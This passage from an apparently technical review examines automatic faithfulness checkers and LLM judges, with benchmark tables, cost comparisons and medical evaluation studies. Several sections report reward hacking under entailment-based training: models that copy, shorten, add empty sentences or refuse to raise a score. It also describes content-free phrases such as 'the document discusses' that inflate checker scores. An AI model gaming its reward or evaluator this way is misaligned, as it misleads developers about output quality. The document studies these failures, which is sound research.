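| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | An article on a fashion photographer calls him only "Richardson". The claim is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reading | 29.6% | A betting company deletes a tweet and says, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The claim says that it apologised. |
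| Knowledge: the reader needs outside facts | 20.1% | The verdict depends on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on precision | 10.1% | A document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds. The claim says "around 198 pounds". |

The betting company example is borderline, because readers can reasonably disagree about whether its statement was an apology. The weight example is clear, since 197.9 is "around 198". The contextual and knowledge examples depend on whether a true addition counts as an error. Terry Richardson's first name, like "Jean-Claude" in the summary about Mr Juncker, is correct and easy to guess but absent from the article. Annotation guidelines that settled in advance whether such additions are errors would probably remove many of these cases.

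### How the ranking changed

Removing the ambiguous claims and correcting the wrong labels raised every model's score and moved MiniCheck-7B from second place to fifth. These are macro F1 scores, and none of the language models saw worked examples in its instructions:

| Model | Original labels | Rank | Corrected set | Rank | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 | 26.7 |
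| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 7 | 79.5 | 7 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 8 | 78.1 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 9 | 67.2 | 9 | 13.5 |

Fourth, fifth and sixth place are effectively tied, because a half-point difference on 1,590 claims could easily be due to chance. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lead MiniCheck-7B more clearly, by four to five points.

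Seo and colleagues were puzzled that the weak Llama 3.1 8B beats o1 in the last column, and they suggest that the original datasets followed different conventions for borderline claims. A simpler explanation is the selection procedure. A claim could be classed as ambiguous only if a language model had contradicted its label with a convincing argument. Other language models will tend to contradict the same labels, so even strong models do worse than guessing, and the more a model resembles the four that made the selection, the lower it will score.

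The corrected ranking also favours language models, because corrections could only move labels towards a language model's verdict, as in the study by Nahum and colleagues. The team left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. MiniCheck-7B should therefore probably fall, but by somewhat less than it did.

### Examples in the prompt and harder claims

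Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of 11 of the 12 language models that Seo and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's score rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1's from 85.4 to 88.7, the highest of any model. Four other sets of examples gave similar results for the four models tested with them.

But the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples allowed claims that the document strongly implied but did not explicitly support. The prompt with examples required o1 to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document. The second rule is stricter, and the share of ambiguous claims that o1 accepted fell from about 86% to 60%, close to MiniCheck-7B's 56%. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the examples and how much from the rule, but a user can adopt both.

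The gap between MiniCheck-7B and the best LLM judge depends heavily on the dataset. On claims from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck-7B scored 86.7 and o1, given examples, scored 90.9. On Hover, where a claim combines facts from several articles, the scores were 76.8 and 87.9. On CoverBench they were 60.0 and 78.5.

Seo and colleagues narrowed this gap with synthetic training data. A language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs", and asks a question about it, such as what a computer program is. It answers the question from a second article, and can then repeat the process with the fact in that answer. Finally, it combines the facts into a claim that the articles together support. To make an unfaithful example, the program removes some of the articles or changes a detail in the claim.

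ClearCheck was trained on the Adversarial NLI data plus 25,200 of these examples. It scored about 84 on Hover and 68 to 69 on CoverBench. Its overall score was 83.8, compared with 81 to 82 without the new examples. So a small checker can learn to combine facts, though it remains well behind the best language models on complex material.

### Small checkers and LLM judges in late 2026

Cheap alternatives to an LLM judge now include "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of answers, give a probability for each, and write no explanation. When the question is whether a document supports a text, the probability that it does is effectively an entailment score. But decision models are much larger than the NLI models of 2020. Developers have published sizes for two of those in the table below, and each has 27 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as BERT-Large.

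In October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI, though not its strongest. One of their tests used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained at least one unfaithful passage:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
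| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| d1 | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 |
| Clef | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 |

Two decision models matched GPT-6 Sol's score at 1% to 2% of its cost, but again, models with equal scores behaved very differently. Perplexity's model found about 646 of the unfaithful responses and raised 55 false alarms, while GPT-6 Sol found about 887 and raised 499. GPT-6 Sol was especially good at isolated errors, catching 91% of the responses with a single unfaithful passage, compared with 57% for Perplexity's model. A different cut-off might make their results more similar. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms could also be real errors that the annotators missed, since LLM judges have found many such errors in older datasets, but nobody has re-checked these false alarms.

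The team raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% by passing the responses that Perplexity's model was least confident about to a second decision model. The combination still cost a few percent as much as GPT-6 Sol. The team used the test data to choose how many responses to pass on, but a fairer procedure lowered the result by half a point at most.

*GauntletScore* describes two other recent comparisons. In one, a judge that cost about a 64th as much as a frontier judge scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy. In the other, Do Rosario and Atef tested a decision model on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact and found no significant difference in accuracy from a frontier model, although the two made different errors. These results are compatible, because 495 claims are too few to reliably detect a three-point difference.

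*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on whether a cited source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, with 624 examples of each task. No judge was best at both, which makes it harder to choose one.

Liu and colleagues did not include MiniCheck or an older NLI model, so their results don't show how either compares with a current LLM judge. The scores from 2025 suggest a gap of a few points on ordinary summaries and answers, and a much larger one on claims that require several steps of reasoning. The gap has probably grown since, as language models have improved.

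For a one-time evaluation, cost matters less than the ratios suggest. At the prices above, checking a thousand responses costs about $4 with GPT-6 Sol and 3 cents with Perplexity's model. In the FActScore study, human checking cost about $4 for a single biography. Checking a million responses would cost about $4,100 with GPT-6 Sol and $34 with Perplexity's model. GPT-6 Sol also takes two seconds per response, while Perplexity's model takes a third of a second. Differences this large matter mainly to people who monitor a busy service or use the score to train another model.

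## Optimising text for the score: stress tests and training rewards

The 2020 Google study warned that a summariser could get the highest entailment score by copying an article's first sentence, though none of the four systems it tested did so. Nearly all the figures so far for agreement with human judgement come from summaries like theirs, which were not optimised for the score.

Such tricks can have almost no effect on a checker's test results, as an invented example shows. Suppose one unfaithful text in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that earns the highest possible score. This lowers the checker's AUC by at most 0.001. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of four unfaithful candidates, the chance that any of them contains the phrase is 0.4%. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and a text with the phrase is picked whenever one is present. Training a model with the score as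 its reward increases the risk further, because a model that happens to produce the phrase learns to repeat it.

A higher score can come with worse text even when the checker makes no mistakes. A summary that only copies an article's first sentence is faithful to the source, and so is an answer that leaves out everything difficult.

### Texts on which surface features mislead

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how far six checkers depend on surface features. They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from such features alone. These included word pairs and names shared with the source, the proportion of new words, and how much shorter the summary was than its source. They then sorted other texts by how well the network did on them:

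- Easy: the network was right and fairly confident.
- Medium: the network was unsure, whether right or wrong.
- Hard: the network was wrong and fairly confident.

All six checkers had their highest AUC on the easy texts and did much worse on the hard ones. AUC fell sharply for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. It fell less for MiniCheck, for a prompted GPT-4o-mini, and for UniEval, a T5 model that answers yes/no questions about a summary.

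Part of this fall would occur even with a perfect checker, because a text counts as hard when the network contradicts the human label, and some of those labels are wrong. Suppose the network judges 75% of texts correctly and, independently, 10% of the labels are wrong. A quarter of the labels that the network contradicts would then be wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. If wrong labels are equally common under both labels, a perfect checker would have a measured AUC of 0.75 on the contradicted texts and 0.96 on the others. The differences between checkers on hard texts are therefore better evidence of reliance on surface features than the size of the fall is.

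### Corrections and harmless edits

A more direct test compares how a checker responds to a real correction with how it responds to an edit that should make no difference. Ramprasad and Wallace took the corrections from GenAudit, a dataset in which people made the smallest edits needed to turn unfaithful summaries into faithful ones. For the harmless edits, they had a GPT-4 model paraphrase the summaries, simplify them, swap in synonyms, add negations that preserved the meaning, or insert an irrelevant sentence from the source.

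GPT-4o-mini consistently rated the corrected summaries higher and changed its scores little after harmless edits. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores barely changed after corrections. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores when an edit reworded a summary with a negation but kept its meaning. For example, one summary said that the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the edited version said that the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought.

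Inserting a source sentence raised most checkers' scores at least as much as a correction did. For example, if a summary has one supported sentence that scores 1 and one invented sentence that scores 0, its average is 0.50, and adding a sentence copied from the source raises the average to 0.67. This increase is reasonable if the score measures how much of the text is supported, but not if it is used to filter out any summary that contains an error, because the invented sentence is still there.

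Mujahid and colleagues repeated the test on summaries of long documents. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased, negated or shortened summaries of legal judgments, and UniEval's dropped after negation on every type of document. MiniCheck's scores hardly changed, except on negated legal summaries. This is weak evidence of robustness, because MiniCheck's scores averaged only 0.11 to 0.19 on the unedited summaries of stories and scientific papers, so they could not fall much further.

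Both studies depend on a language model to edit text without changing the facts. Ramprasad and Wallace spot-checked the edits by hand. Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with an NLI model, which is somewhat circular because their study tests whether such models can recognise a harmless edit.

An older test, GO FIGURE, inserted errors into summaries and measured whether scores fell as the number of errors increased. Gharsallah and colleagues report that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L often failed this test and sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors.

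### Phrases with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace next tried to raise scores deliberately. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in each checker's top-scoring fifth of summaries and used them to build the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Neither the fragment nor the sentence contains any information about the document's subject.

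On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a factual correction did. This increase was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones, so a developer could raise a leaderboard score more by adding a phrase than by using a better model. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, the phrases hardly changed the scores.

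The table shows some of the more striking cases, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked by hand:

| Checker | Summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
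| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, all four summaries fail alone and three pass with the phrase added. For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is the average of the summary's score and the phrase's score. The phrase raises this average because it counts as an extra sentence and gets a high score. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would stop the phrase from raising the score, but in SummaC's tests that change made the checker less accurate. For SummaC-Conv and AlignScore, the combined score is well above the average, so something else must be contributing.

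A checker needs to handle even unnatural inputs like these if a team uses its score as a reward, because training moves a model towards whatever scores well. A team that only grades ordinary summaries has some reason to excuse failures on such inputs, though the words "document discusses" came from real summaries with high scores. Ramprasad and Wallace add that it is unclear what would count as an unnatural input, because researchers present checkers as suitable for any document and any summary.

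### Judges that know too much

GPT-4o-mini was robust to these tricks but had a different weakness. An LLM judge is trained on much of Wikipedia, so its verdict may reflect its training data instead of the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, which pairs claims from Wikipedia with false versions and includes a supporting document for each. In an invented example, the genuine article gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and the altered one gives it as Bern. Given the altered article, a judge of faithfulness should prefer the summary with Bern.

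With genuine articles, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With altered articles, where the unsupported summary was the true one, it did so in 3.1%. That figure understates the practical effect, because the average gap between the two scores also shrank, and a judge can rank two summaries correctly but still put both on the same side of a cut-off. The gap might have shrunk partly because the altered articles support their claims less clearly than genuine ones do.

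Other studies have found the same tendency when a judge marks answers against a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for incorrect ones and found that LLM judges often failed to follow them. *Task Matters* (2025) found that when GPT-4o disagreed with human annotators, it tended to rely on its own knowledge. The paper suggests that stronger models may be worse, but it infers this from GPT-5.2's behaviour on tasks other than judging.

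The effect is probably small for most news summaries. It is a bigger concern for fiction, documents that contain myths or errors, and facts that have changed since the judge was trained.

### Entailment as a training reward

The most thorough test of entailment as a reward is Roit, Ferret and colleagues' *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). They took T5 summarisers trained on XSum, the BBC collection that the Google study used, and trained them further by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model generates summaries, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. The large NLI model from the *TRUE* benchmark supplied the reward.

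The reward has two parts. When the summary is complete, the model receives the logarithm of the probability that the article entails it. At every token, it also pays a penalty for moving away from the original summariser:

reward at a token = (1 − α) × r + α × ln(P_original / P_new)

Here r is ln P(entailment) at the end of the summary and 0 before that. P_original and P_new are the probabilities that the original and current models give to the token. On average, the second term penalises drift from the original model. This is a common technique called a KL penalty, and the constant α sets its weight.

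The value of α can determine whether a change to a summary raises the overall reward. As a rough example, suppose a new summary raises the entailment probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and each of its 20 tokens is twice as likely as it was under the original model. With α at 0.1, the gain is 0.9 × ln 9 = 1.98 and the penalty is 0.1 × 20 × ln 2 = 1.39, so the overall reward rises. With α at 0.2, the gain is 1.76 and the penalty is 2.77, so it falls.

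Roit and colleagues trained one model with each of these values, using a lower sampling temperature (less random output) for the second. Three raters then judged each model's summaries of 100 articles. They were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault. All figures except length are percentages.

| Summaries by | Entailed, by the NLI model | Supported, by people | Salient, by people | Concise, by people | Length (tokens) | Words also in the article |
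|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 | 68.9 |
| Trained, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| Trained, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 | 75.0 |

Training on the score doubled the share of summaries that people found supported, a far larger gain than the Google team got by choosing among four candidates. Retraining the summariser only on article-summary pairs that passed the NLI model raised the share to just 31.3%. The best model's summaries were 18% shorter than the original model's and used more of the article's words, but the copied stretches still averaged only about one word. People also found these summaries more salient and concise.

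Training made the score much less useful for finding the errors that remained. Before training, the NLI model rejected 36% of summaries and people found 73% unsupported, so the model could have caught up to half of the bad ones. After training with α at 0.1, it rejected only 5% while people still found 43% unsupported, so it could catch at most about one in eight. These limits are approximate because the NLI figures cover the full test set and the human ones only 100 articles. A developer who saw only the 95% score might think the problem was nearly solved.

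### What the reward missed

Roit and colleagues examined 39 of the best model's summaries that a majority of raters had found unsupported. In 28 of them, the error was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title, and the NLI model had accepted most of these. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. They treat the title as correct and suspect that the NLI model accepted it because of prior knowledge. If so, such knowledge can mislead an NLI model much as it misleads an LLM judge.

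They also studied 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training with α at 0.2, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. In a summary about two astronauts, for example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". For XSum this is mostly an improvement, because so many of the details were invented.

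The same training can over-optimise the score. The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters against 11 billion for the largest, raised its score by writing summaries half as long as the journalists' sentences. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can satisfy the reward without losing its other skills, and that the penalty guards better against poor summaries when the original model is larger.

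A more accurate checker leaves fewer mistakes to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a different task, in which a judge marks medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. One judge agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76% to 82% of its verdicts. When that judge supplied the reward, its marks rose sharply during training, while the panel's marks rose much less and then levelled off. The problem was smaller but still present with a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time.

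Two weak checkers may also compensate for each other's errors. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, scored pairs of similar summaries with SummaC-Conv and a measure of sentence similarity. They kept only the pairs in which both metrics scored the same summary higher, and trained four summarisers to favour the higher-scoring summaries. AlignScore, which was not used in training, rose for all four, from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART on XSum. But GPT-4o-mini rated the summaries from before this training better overall in seven of eight comparisons, because they kept more detail. The study used no human raters, so it is unclear whether readers would miss those details or be better off without them.

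### Copying as the winning strategy

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied longer texts, where there is more to lose. Their models answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that MiniCheck-7B finds supported. The reward favours copying even if MiniCheck is always right. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that are supported, s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, and ρ the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Then

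reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In RAGTruth, human labels on answers give s_c = 98.1% and s_a = 87.8%. At these values, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the reward from 0.90 to 0.95, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable. The checkers' bias towards copied wording, which Godbole and Jia found in ordinary outputs, would add to this incentive to copy.

Pham and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. The table describes its answers to questions from the ASQA dataset. "Empty sentences" are those that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. All figures except length are percentages.

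| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length (words) | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Training on the reward alone produced answers of 14 words, most of them copied, that contained far fewer of the expected facts. Adding the KL penalty reduced copying, but the model refused more questions and wrote more empty sentences. Penalising copying made it refuse almost two thirds of the questions. A refusal contains no claim about the subject that a checker could reject.

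Roit and colleagues had much better results with a KL penalty. Their summariser started with many real errors, so removing them was an effective way to raise the score. Qwen3.5-9B already had 87% of its sentences supported, so correcting errors could raise its score less. A summariser also has no option to refuse.

### Paying only for a model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to score each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words are copied in runs of five or more, or if the question alone supports it. Otherwise its credit depends on p, MiniCheck's probability that the passages support it:

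credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, or 0 if p is below 0.5

A probability of 0.75 gives a reward of 0.58, and a probability of 1 gives a reward of 1. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model sampled for the same question. The usual method instead gives every sentence in an answer the same reward, so it also reinforces empty sentences in good answers.

On ASQA, the resulting model copied less than the original, wrote slightly longer answers and almost never refused. To check the gain without an automatic judge, two annotators labelled sentences from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, without knowing which version had written them. For each of 250 questions, they saw one sentence that the original model had written itself and one from the trained model. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a relative fall of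 25%. The fall on the same set of questions was about 38% when measured by an LLM judge and by another MiniCheck model, neither used in training. The human sample is too small to show that the automatic measures overstate the fall, but it gives no reason to trust the larger figure.

The annotators also compared 75 pairs of whole answers. They preferred the new method's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. That lead could be due to chance. The new method led by 28 to 14 against models trained with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty, which is stronger evidence of a real preference.

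Choosing the method with the higher reward would have meant choosing the wrong one. Across four models and five sets of questions, training on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty gave an average reward of 92.7%, compared with 90.6% for the new method. But an LLM judge preferred the new method's answers in 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

The new method never rewards a model for declining to answer, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly refused because the passages did not contain the answer. On those questions, the LLM judge usually preferred the refusal, and the new method won only 32% of 181 comparisons.

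## Medical summaries judged by experts

Most of the human labels so far came from crowdworkers or researchers who read news and encyclopedia articles. Checking medical text requires clinical training, and clinicians' time is expensive. For *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. Entailment scores could save much of that work if they agreed closely with specialists, but agreement was weak to moderate in the studies that have tested them on medical text.

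### Trial summaries with a single annotator

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) took 200 completed trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, most of them cancer trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial for doctors, patients and insurers, which gave 600 summaries per model. Williams prompted the models to use only the registry record. A small NLI model then scored each sentence with the record as the premise, and Williams averaged the entailment probabilities over each summary.

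One person rated 51 of the 1,800 summaries. Williams doesn't identify this annotator or mention any clinical training, so the study can't show how well the score agrees with experts. The annotator rated six dimensions from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims, followed by 2.29 for the accuracy of numerical results.

Mean entailment had a Spearman correlation of 0.304 with the composite of the six marks (p = 0.030). Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval:

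1. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.304 is 0.314.
2. The standard error on this scale is 1/√(51 − 3), or 0.144.
3. The interval is 0.314 ± 1.96 × 0.144, or 0.031 to 0.597.
4. Converting back to correlations gives 0.03 to 0.53.

The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to fairly strong. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on each side would take around 320 rated summaries.

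Even the evidence for a positive correlation is weak. Williams tried three versions of the score and chose the one that agreed best with the annotator. With three attempts, the usual correction requires a p-value below 0.017, but the p-value was 0.030.

The strongest single correlation, about 0.47, seems to have the wrong sign. It is between the average probability of contradiction and the mark for selective reporting, where a high mark means balanced reporting. Unless Williams reversed the scale without mentioning it, summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to get better marks, which undercuts Williams's conclusion that contradiction scores detect one-sided summaries.

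### Why the score missed unsupported claims

Mean entailment correlated most weakly with the marks for unsupported claims (−0.058). The same calculation gives an interval of −0.33 to 0.22, which rules out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one.

Williams argues that a plausible invention can score normally if it doesn't contradict the source, because entailment measures whether a sentence is consistent with the source, not whether it comes from it. That describes a test for contradiction, not entailment. In Williams's example, a summary adds a drug's mechanism of action, which the trial record never mentions. A correct NLI model would classify this sentence as neutral, so the failure must lie in the model, the scoring or the labels.

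The problem most likely lies in the entailment model. Mean entailment was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the record supported only about a fifth of what the summaries contained, which is hard to reconcile with average marks of 2.7 for statistical integrity and selective reporting. The entailment model probably failed to recognise support for many faithful sentences. If those sentences score nearly as low as invented ones, the score can't be used to distinguish them. Williams gave the model the whole record as one premise and doesn't mention what happened to records that exceeded the model's input limit.

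Averaging adds to the problem, because one invented sentence lowers a summary's score only slightly but could lead the annotator to give the summary the lowest mark. The labels also come from one person using a three-point scale, so they contain many ties and an unknown amount of noise. Sentence-level labels would help separate these causes by showing whether unsupported sentences scored lower than supported ones.

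The weakness also affects the paper's main result. Williams added research abstracts to the prompts and found that the mean entailment score rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, a test can detect even a tiny change in the score. Since the score didn't track the most common fault, the increase is little evidence that the new summaries contained fewer unsupported claims.

### Hospital summaries judged by six clinicians

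An earlier study used better-qualified readers and labelled individual sentences. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, trained a summariser on about 82,000 hospital admissions. Six practising clinicians judged its summaries of 29 admissions of patients with HIV, with an average of 24 clinical notes per admission. They checked every diagnosis, drug, procedure and planned action, about 27 per summary, and found a fault in 18% of these items.

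For each of the 245 sentences, Adams and colleagues compared the share of faulty items with several automatic scores. The entailment score came from SummaC-Conv or, in the clinical version, from an NLI model trained on biomedical text and on MedNLI, a set of entailment pairs labelled by clinicians. BARTScore is the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the source. CTC estimates how many of the sentence's words are invented. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with the clinicians' judgements.

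| Score | General version | Clinical version | General, plus copying | Clinical, plus copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.539 | 0.516 | 0.542 | 0.547 |
| CTC | 0.507 | 0.439 | 0.522 | 0.514 |
| Entailment | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.524 | 0.535 |
| Share of words copied from the notes | 0.457 | | | |

Entailment did no better than counting copied words. Its correlation is also slightly inflated, because it is the best result from several ways of choosing which source sentences to compare. Scoring against as much of the record as each model could read worked far worse, as it did on other long documents. But combining the entailment score with the count of copied words did better than either alone, so entailment adds some information that the count alone does not provide.

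Clinical training made no difference to entailment and lowered the other two scores. Adams and colleagues attribute this to copying. The summariser took 95% of its words from the notes, compared with 88% in the clinicians' own summaries, and the clinical versions of the scores relied less on copying. On the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the correlation for BARTScore was 0.30 without clinical training and 0.42 to 0.43 with it. Since current language models reword their sources more, clinical training may matter more for their summaries than the table suggests. The entailment comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of clinical training, because the clinical model returned only three possible values and lacked SummaC-Conv's extra trained layer.

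A later result suggests that the kind of training matters more than the subject matter. In *MedHal* (2025), an NLI model trained on general and medical pairs had a macro F1 of 0.58 at detecting medical hallucinations. Llama 3 8B, a much larger general model, reached 0.70 with two examples in its prompt and 0.90 after training on the dataset's own examples. The hallucinations are synthetic, so the 0.90 may not carry over to real errors.

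### Medical evidence summarised for reviewers and patients

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, report near-zero correlations between automated metrics and human judgements, including for a metric they call "NLI". That metric uses numerical representations from a model trained on NLI pairs to measure how similar a summary is to a reference summary, so it doesn't test entailment.

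The texts were 597 summaries by six systems, which had to draw conclusions from the studies behind Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence). Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training compared each one with the conclusions that the review's authors had written. They judged whether the two texts agreed on three points, shown here with their correlations with the metrics:

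| Metric | Patients, treatment and outcome | Direction of the effect | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NLI" similarity | 0.053 | −0.011 | −0.063 |
| Similarity, biomedical model | 0.142 | −0.017 | −0.093 |
| Overlap of patients, treatments and outcomes | 0.358 | 0.033 | 0.050 |

Biomedical training helped a little in recognising the subject of a review but didn't help in recognising the direction of its finding. This is unsurprising, since "the drug reduces blood pressure" and "the drug does not reduce blood pressure" use almost the same words but contradict each other. Poor labels can't explain the result for direction, because the annotators agreed well on direction, with a kappa of 0.78 for the machine summaries and 0.85 for the reviewers' conclusions. They agreed much less on outcomes (0.24) and patients (0.33).

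*FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers that compare a summary with its source. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca rewrote the abstracts of 115 trials in plain language, and two fifth-year medical students rated how accurately each version conveyed the patients, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and results. The Spearman correlation with the average rating was 0.348 for AlignScore, 0.219 for DAE, which tests entailment for small grammatical units, and 0.619 for GPT-4 as a judge.

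The comparison favours GPT-4 because Joseph and colleagues prompted it with questions modelled on the students' own. The students also gave the lowest rating when an element was missing, a fault that AlignScore and DAE don't measure. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) later reported a Pearson correlation of 0.61 for another checker on the same summaries, which matches GPT-4's result.

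### How often clinicians agree with each other

The clinicians in Chung and colleagues' study marked each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's record. Some statements were whole sentences, and others were simple claims that a language model had extracted. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its own verdicts after retrieving relevant facts from the record. These are the results for summaries that a language model wrote:

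| Statements | Two clinicians agree | Judge agrees with the consensus | One clinician agrees with the majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 94% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92% |

By the estimates in the last column, the judge is about level with a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on simple claims. Chung and colleagues conclude that their system exceeds the average clinician, a claim repeated in the review *Artificial Authority*, but their abstract compares the judge's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on simple claims. It also compares the judge with a consensus and the clinicians with each other, which is a harder test for the clinicians. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree but only one clinician is outvoted, so a clinician disagrees with the majority about half as often as with a colleague.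 The estimates are based on this ratio, and they favor the clinicians somewhat because each clinician's vote helped to form the majority.

High overall agreement also hides disagreement about errors. Among simple claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was only 34%. Some drop was inevitable because this group excludes every claim that all three accepted. But a two-to-one split gives an agreement of 33%, so the three clinicians can rarely have been unanimous that a claim was unsupported. Overall agreement on simple claims was 73.3% for doctor-written summaries. The doctors had drawn on conversations and notes that weren't in the record, so the clinicians often had to decide whether a statement was wrong or merely missing from the record.

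People can disagree even more about other qualities. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025), human assessors comparing the relevance of summaries agreed 67% of the time, but this was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa = −0.03). Automatic measures of factuality again correlated only weakly with human judgement.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger comparison of LLM judges with experts, and tested six open-weight models on German hospital texts. A judge chosen for its close alignment with the experts picked a different category from their panel on 57.2% of ratings. A single expert would often differ from the panel too, since the human benchmark on report summaries was an average distance of 0.53 points from the median. But the judge's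 errors were more one-sided, and its ratings of those summaries' accuracy were too high far more often than too low.

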